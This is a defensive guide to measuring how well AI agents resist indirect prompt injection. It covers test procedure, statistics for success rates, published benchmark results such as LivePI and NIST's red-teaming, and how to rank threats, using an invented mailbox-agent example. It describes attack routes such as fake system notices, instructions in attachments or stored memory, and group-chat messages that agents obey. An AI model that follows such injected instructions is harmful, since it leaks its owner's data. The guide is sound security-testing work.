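For each catalogue entry that matters to its system, a team can record which versions of the attack it has tested, how often they succeeded with and without a control, and how much ordinary work the control disrupted. Indirect prompt injection, AML.T0051.001 in ATLAS, is a good first entry because it applies to almost any agent that reads other people's text.

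### The procedure for one entry

1. Name the asset and the trust boundary. For the mailbox agent, the asset is the owner's bank statements, and the boundary lies between incoming mail and the model.
2. List the distinct implementations of the attack that could cross that boundary.
3. Choose a control and name the person responsible for keeping it working.
4. Run each implementation many times with the control off, then again with it on.
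5. Record how many attacks succeeded and how many ordinary tasks the agent completed in each condition.
6. Repeat the tests whenever the model, a tool or a permission changes.

Listing the implementations takes the most judgement. Damianakis and Psounis offer a starting point by dividing six classes of injection into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques, such as claiming authority, imitating a tool's output and writing in another language. Popular benchmarks are a poor source for the list, since four common ones for agents use only two to four of the six classes. Among the attacks Damianakis and Psounis labelled, only 5% of those from benchmarks disguised their text, for example by encoding or rewording it, compared with 69% of those from the LLMail-Inject competition.

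The list should also reflect where an attacker can realistically put text. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan tested a new model on 85 recorded agent sessions, some of them in OpenClaw. Gray Swan placed injections only in places that any malicious outsider could reasonably have reached.

The team should change only the control between the two conditions and clear the agent's memory between attacks. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes a similar method that isolates one variable at a time and uses adaptive attacks. The team should also judge whether an attack succeeded by what happened outside the model. For example, if the attack was meant to email out a bank statement, the team can check the outgoing mail log to see whether it was sent.

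### An invented example

Suppose the mailbox agent's developers install a filter that tries to remove instructions from incoming mail. All the figures in this example are invented. The developers list eight implementations and have time to test two:

| Implementation | Attempts with the filter on |
|---|---|
| A plain request in the body of an email | 30 |
| A request that claims to come from the owner | 30 |
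| Text formatted to look like a system notice | 0 |
| Text in another language or a code | 0 |
| An instruction inside an attachment | 0 |
| An instruction on a linked web page | 0 |
| An instruction spread over several emails | 0 |
| An instruction that the agent stores and follows later | 0 |

Their record for the entry looks like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Implementations tested | 2 of 8 |
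| Successful attacks, filter off | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| Successful attacks, filter on | 0 of 60 |
| Ordinary tasks completed, filter off | 94 of 100 |
| Ordinary tasks completed, filter on | 88 of 100 |
| Person responsible | The engineer who maintains the mail connection |
| Valid for | The model, tools and permissions in use on the test date |

The filter clearly helped against the two attacks, but a true success rate above zero could still produce no successes in 60 attempts. If an attack works with probability *p*, the chance that 60 independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>60</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%, so the developers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 5%. The rule of three gives a quick approximation of this upper bound, 3/*n* after *n* attempts without a success.

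The 5% bound applies only to an equal mix of the two tested implementations. Each had 30 attempts, so the bound for either one alone is about 10%. The test gives no bound for the other six, and its results would be the same if the filter never looked inside attachments. The developers have tested 2/8 of the entry's implementations, a fraction called implementation coverage that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense introduced for ordinary networks. A coverage map would still show the entry in green.

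### What happens when the attacker keeps trying

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. If *p* is 1%, which is well within the developers' bound, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If *p* is 5%, the chance is over 99%.

Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. It underestimates the risk when attackers learn from their failures. NIST staff, working with the UK AI Security Institute, developed new attacks against an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The best existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the team had not used to develop it.

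The formula overestimates an attacker's success when it uses an average across tasks whose success rates differ widely. NIST's staff also gave an attacker 25 attempts at each of five malicious goals. The average success rate for one attempt was 57%, so the formula predicts near-certain success after 25. The measured rate was 80%, probably because some attacks almost never worked however often NIST's staff repeated them. A team should therefore apply the formula to each implementation and task separately or, better, run the repeated attempts and count the successes.

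Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks which beat the most robust models in their competition also worked on other models 44–81% of the time. The risks to separate agents are therefore not independent, including when a company runs 1,000 copies of the same agent.

The developers' own 60 attempts may have the same problem. If they ran six wordings ten times each, they learned much more about those six than about other wordings. The 5% bound would then be too low, even for the implementations they tested.

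### The same care with a published figure

In Shan and colleagues' tests of OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 with an added approval layer did best, stopping 43 of 47 attacks, or 91.5%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the uncertainty in a proportion, runs from about 80% to 97%. Without the layer, the model stopped 39 attacks, with an interval of about 70% to 91%.

Both conditions used the same scenarios, so comparing results scenario by scenario is more informative than comparing the two intervals, which overlap. Four scenarios changed from a successful attack to a blocked one, and none appear to have changed the other way. If the layer had no effect and each change was equally likely to go in either direction, all four would favour the layer one time in 16. This is mild evidence that the layer helped this model.

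An interval like this also assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of the attacks the agent will face, which they aren't, because the researchers wrote them to fit six categories. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* draws this distinction between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions and its accuracy on the wider set they represent. The paper's statistical models also estimate how hard each question is, but they can't identify attacks that a team's test left out.

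There are two conflicting defence rates for OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5. The 95% interval is about 17% to 42% for Shan and colleagues' result and 69% to 81% for Wang and colleagues', so chance alone can't explain the difference.

### A benchmark that follows most of the procedure

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) comes closest to filling in a complete record for indirect prompt injection. The researchers ran OpenClaw on a real server with test accounts for email, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. Seven places where an instruction could arrive, 12 ways of presenting it and five malicious goals gave 420 possible combinations, of which they built the 169 that suited their setup.

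The table shows the lowest and highest attack success rates among five backbone models:

| Where the instruction arrived | Cases | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| Files on the computer | 50 | 0% | 50% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 20% |
| Public web notes | 50 | 0% | 20% |
| **All cases** | **169** | **10.7%** | **29.6%** |

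All of these attacks could go under one ATLAS number, yet they need different fixes. Group chats were the worst because OpenClaw passed messages from other group members to the model in the same role as the owner's requests. The agent obeyed people who had never paired with it, whichever model it ran on. A team that tested only email would have measured a 2% attack success rate with Claude Opus 4.6 and could have missed a route that worked every time. The repository result is much less certain, because four successes in four attempts gives a 95% interval of about 51% to 100%.

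Zhao and colleagues then added a filter for incoming text and a set of rules that allow each tool call, block it or send it to a person for review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to zero. To measure the burden on the owner, they ran 123 ordinary tasks, which produced 899 tool calls. The rules sent eight of the calls for review and blocked one.

That is a very good result for such a small burden, but Zhao and colleagues say they aimed the rules at the attacks in their own benchmark. They tested the defence on only one model and report no repeated runs. They also count an attack as stopped when it reaches a person for review, so the zero depends on that person rejecting it. The share of interrupted tool calls only roughly measures lost usefulness, because one blocked call can ruin a whole task.

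### Tools that start from a catalogue

MITRE is building tools that would make these tests easier to run. The chatbot attack playbooks that Cunningham and Dotter describe are scripts that let the tester choose the model. As of May 2026, MITRE planned to release the code publicly and add plugins for Caldera, its tool for automating simulated attacks. It doesn't appear to have announced either since.

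MITRE released two ATLAS plugins for Caldera, Arsenal and Almanac, in early 2023. *CALDERA + ATLAS* packages them with sample machine-learning services for practice. The plugins predate today's agents, so a team testing a mailbox agent would still have to write its own scenarios for email, memory and tools. The new chatbot playbooks will probably need similar work, since a chatbot test doesn't show what happens when the model can send a file.

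Some commercial tools let a tester choose attacks by ATLAS tactic, but their labels can be as imprecise as those in a threat model. In ATLAS, "resource development" covers an attacker's preparations, but the tests listed under that tactic in promptfoo's documentation check whether a model helps with cybercrime, illegal drugs or weapons. A team could pass those tests and mark the tactic as tested without having tested anything related to an attacker's preparations.

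Teams can also run tests automatically each time they build a new version. Adam Wilson's *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (2025) tests one ATLAS mitigation this way, measuring how well guidelines that steer a model's behaviour work against prompt injection. Each build then gives a new measurement for that catalogue entry.

### Which tests report results by catalogue entry

Only some current tests follow a catalogue's categories. Wang and colleagues use ATT&CK's tactics, Shan and colleagues use six broader categories, and Maiorano and *Conartist* use OWASP's categories. None of these tests gives a separate success rate for each ATLAS technique.

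Zhao and colleagues group their test results by where the malicious instruction arrived, and NIST's staff grouped theirs by the attacker's goal. These groupings are often more useful to a developer than an ATLAS technique number, because they show which channel to fix or which loss to expect. A team can add the ATLAS number afterwards, as long as it keeps the detailed results.

A general safety score is a poor substitute for testing an agent against the technique in a catalogue entry. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 benchmarks and ran 12 models on four of them. Agreement among the four rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), which is no better than chance. Some disagreement was likely because the four benchmarks covered three different kinds of risk. But a buyer can't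 assume that the safest model on one benchmark will resist prompt injection.

### What government bodies recommend

Recent official guidance supports most steps of the procedure. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 by six cyber agencies in five countries, recommends threat modelling with up-to-date lists such as OWASP's and ATLAS. It tells developers to base their test scenarios on threat models and to evaluate agents under changes of model, tools and access. It also recommends attacking the agent in a sandbox before deployment and defining who owns each risk. However, its sections on evaluation and red teaming set no minimum number of attempts and no acceptable success rate.

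Staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) recommend testing with new attacks as well as known ones, making repeated attempts, and reporting results separately for each malicious task. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, they also say that public competitions are a good way to find attacks on models that resist the known ones.

More formal standards are still at an early stage. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 that covers agents as well as models, from setting objectives to reporting results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, published a guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July. The guide excludes red teaming and tests of agents,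 though it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) has a useful template for the written record. It covers the threat model, the agent's tools and level of autonomy, results with 95% intervals, and plots of risk against usefulness. It also covers the settings and examples of failures, which another team would need to repeat the test.

### Costs, stale tests and tuning

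Testing all eight implementations in the invented example 30 times each, with the filter on and off, would take 480 runs, and the ordinary tasks would add 200. At two minutes per run, that is about 23 hours of agent time for one catalogue entry. Lowering the bound to 1% for each implementation would take 300 attempts without a success, or 2,400 runs with the filter on. A small team can't do this for every entry after every change.

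One compromise is to run a few dozen attacks automatically after each change, and the full set only when the agent gets a new model or permission. The short test would catch a filter that had stopped working, but probably not a rise in attack success from 1% to 3%.

Test results also go out of date. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that an attack success rate describes one test session and may not be reproducible. They recommend averaging over repeated runs and testing again when the application's structure changes. The attacks need updating as well, because a test that every model passes no longer distinguishes strong defences from weak ones.

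Teams will also tune their defences to the tests they know, often without meaning to. An engineer who sees an attack succeed fixes that attack, and the next score improves whether or not the agent resists any others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping test questions or answers private, since a model trained on them may score higher than it would on unseen ones. For an agent, the developers could fix problems using one set of attacks while a colleague reserves a second set for the final measurement. Once the developers have worked on failures in the second set, they need a new one.

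An outside attacker is only a partial solution. The *Beam Model Technical Report* cautions that Gray Swan's automated attacker had trained against Claude models. A different model could therefore look safer than it is because the attacker had trained less against it.

### Which entries to test first

A team that can test only a few entries should rank them by harm, meaning what the owner would lose, and by exposure, meaning how easily an attacker can reach the boundary and how often the agent crosses it. For the mailbox agent, the ranking might look like this:

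| Attack | Harm | Exposure | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email makes the agent send out bank statements | High, because nobody can call them back | High, because anyone can send an email | First |
| A malicious extension steals login details | High | Medium, because the owner rarely installs one | Second |
| A flood of emails runs up the bill | Low, with a spending limit | High | Third |
| An attacker copies the model through repeated queries | None for this team, which rents its model | Low | Don't test |

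A team shouldn't set its priorities by measured success rates alone. One of the five malicious goals in NIST's tests was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to steal the owner's largest files, delete them and demand a ransom. The ransom attack deserves attention even if it succeeds much less often. NIST's staff were most concerned about goals that combined a high success rate with serious harm, such as making the agent download and run a malicious program.

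Incident records can help a team estimate exposure, but incident counts can mislead. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) assigns OWASP's agent categories to 451 incidents, 350 of which have more than one category. It describes the categories as a way to search for documented mechanisms, not as a measure of severity or real-world risk. Some of the records are research demonstrations, so a category may be common because researchers find it interesting. If two catalogue entries have equal harm and exposure, a team can use ATLAS's maturity labels to prioritise the one that attackers have already used.

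A small team can also lower an entry's priority by removing a permission the attack needs. If the mailbox agent can only write drafts, the developers need to confirm that the send function is unavailable and check for other ways the agent could send data, such as web requests. They don't need 300 attempts to estimate how often an email makes it send a bank statement. Ordinary code enforces the permission and gives the same result each time, so a few runs are enough unless someone restores the permission.
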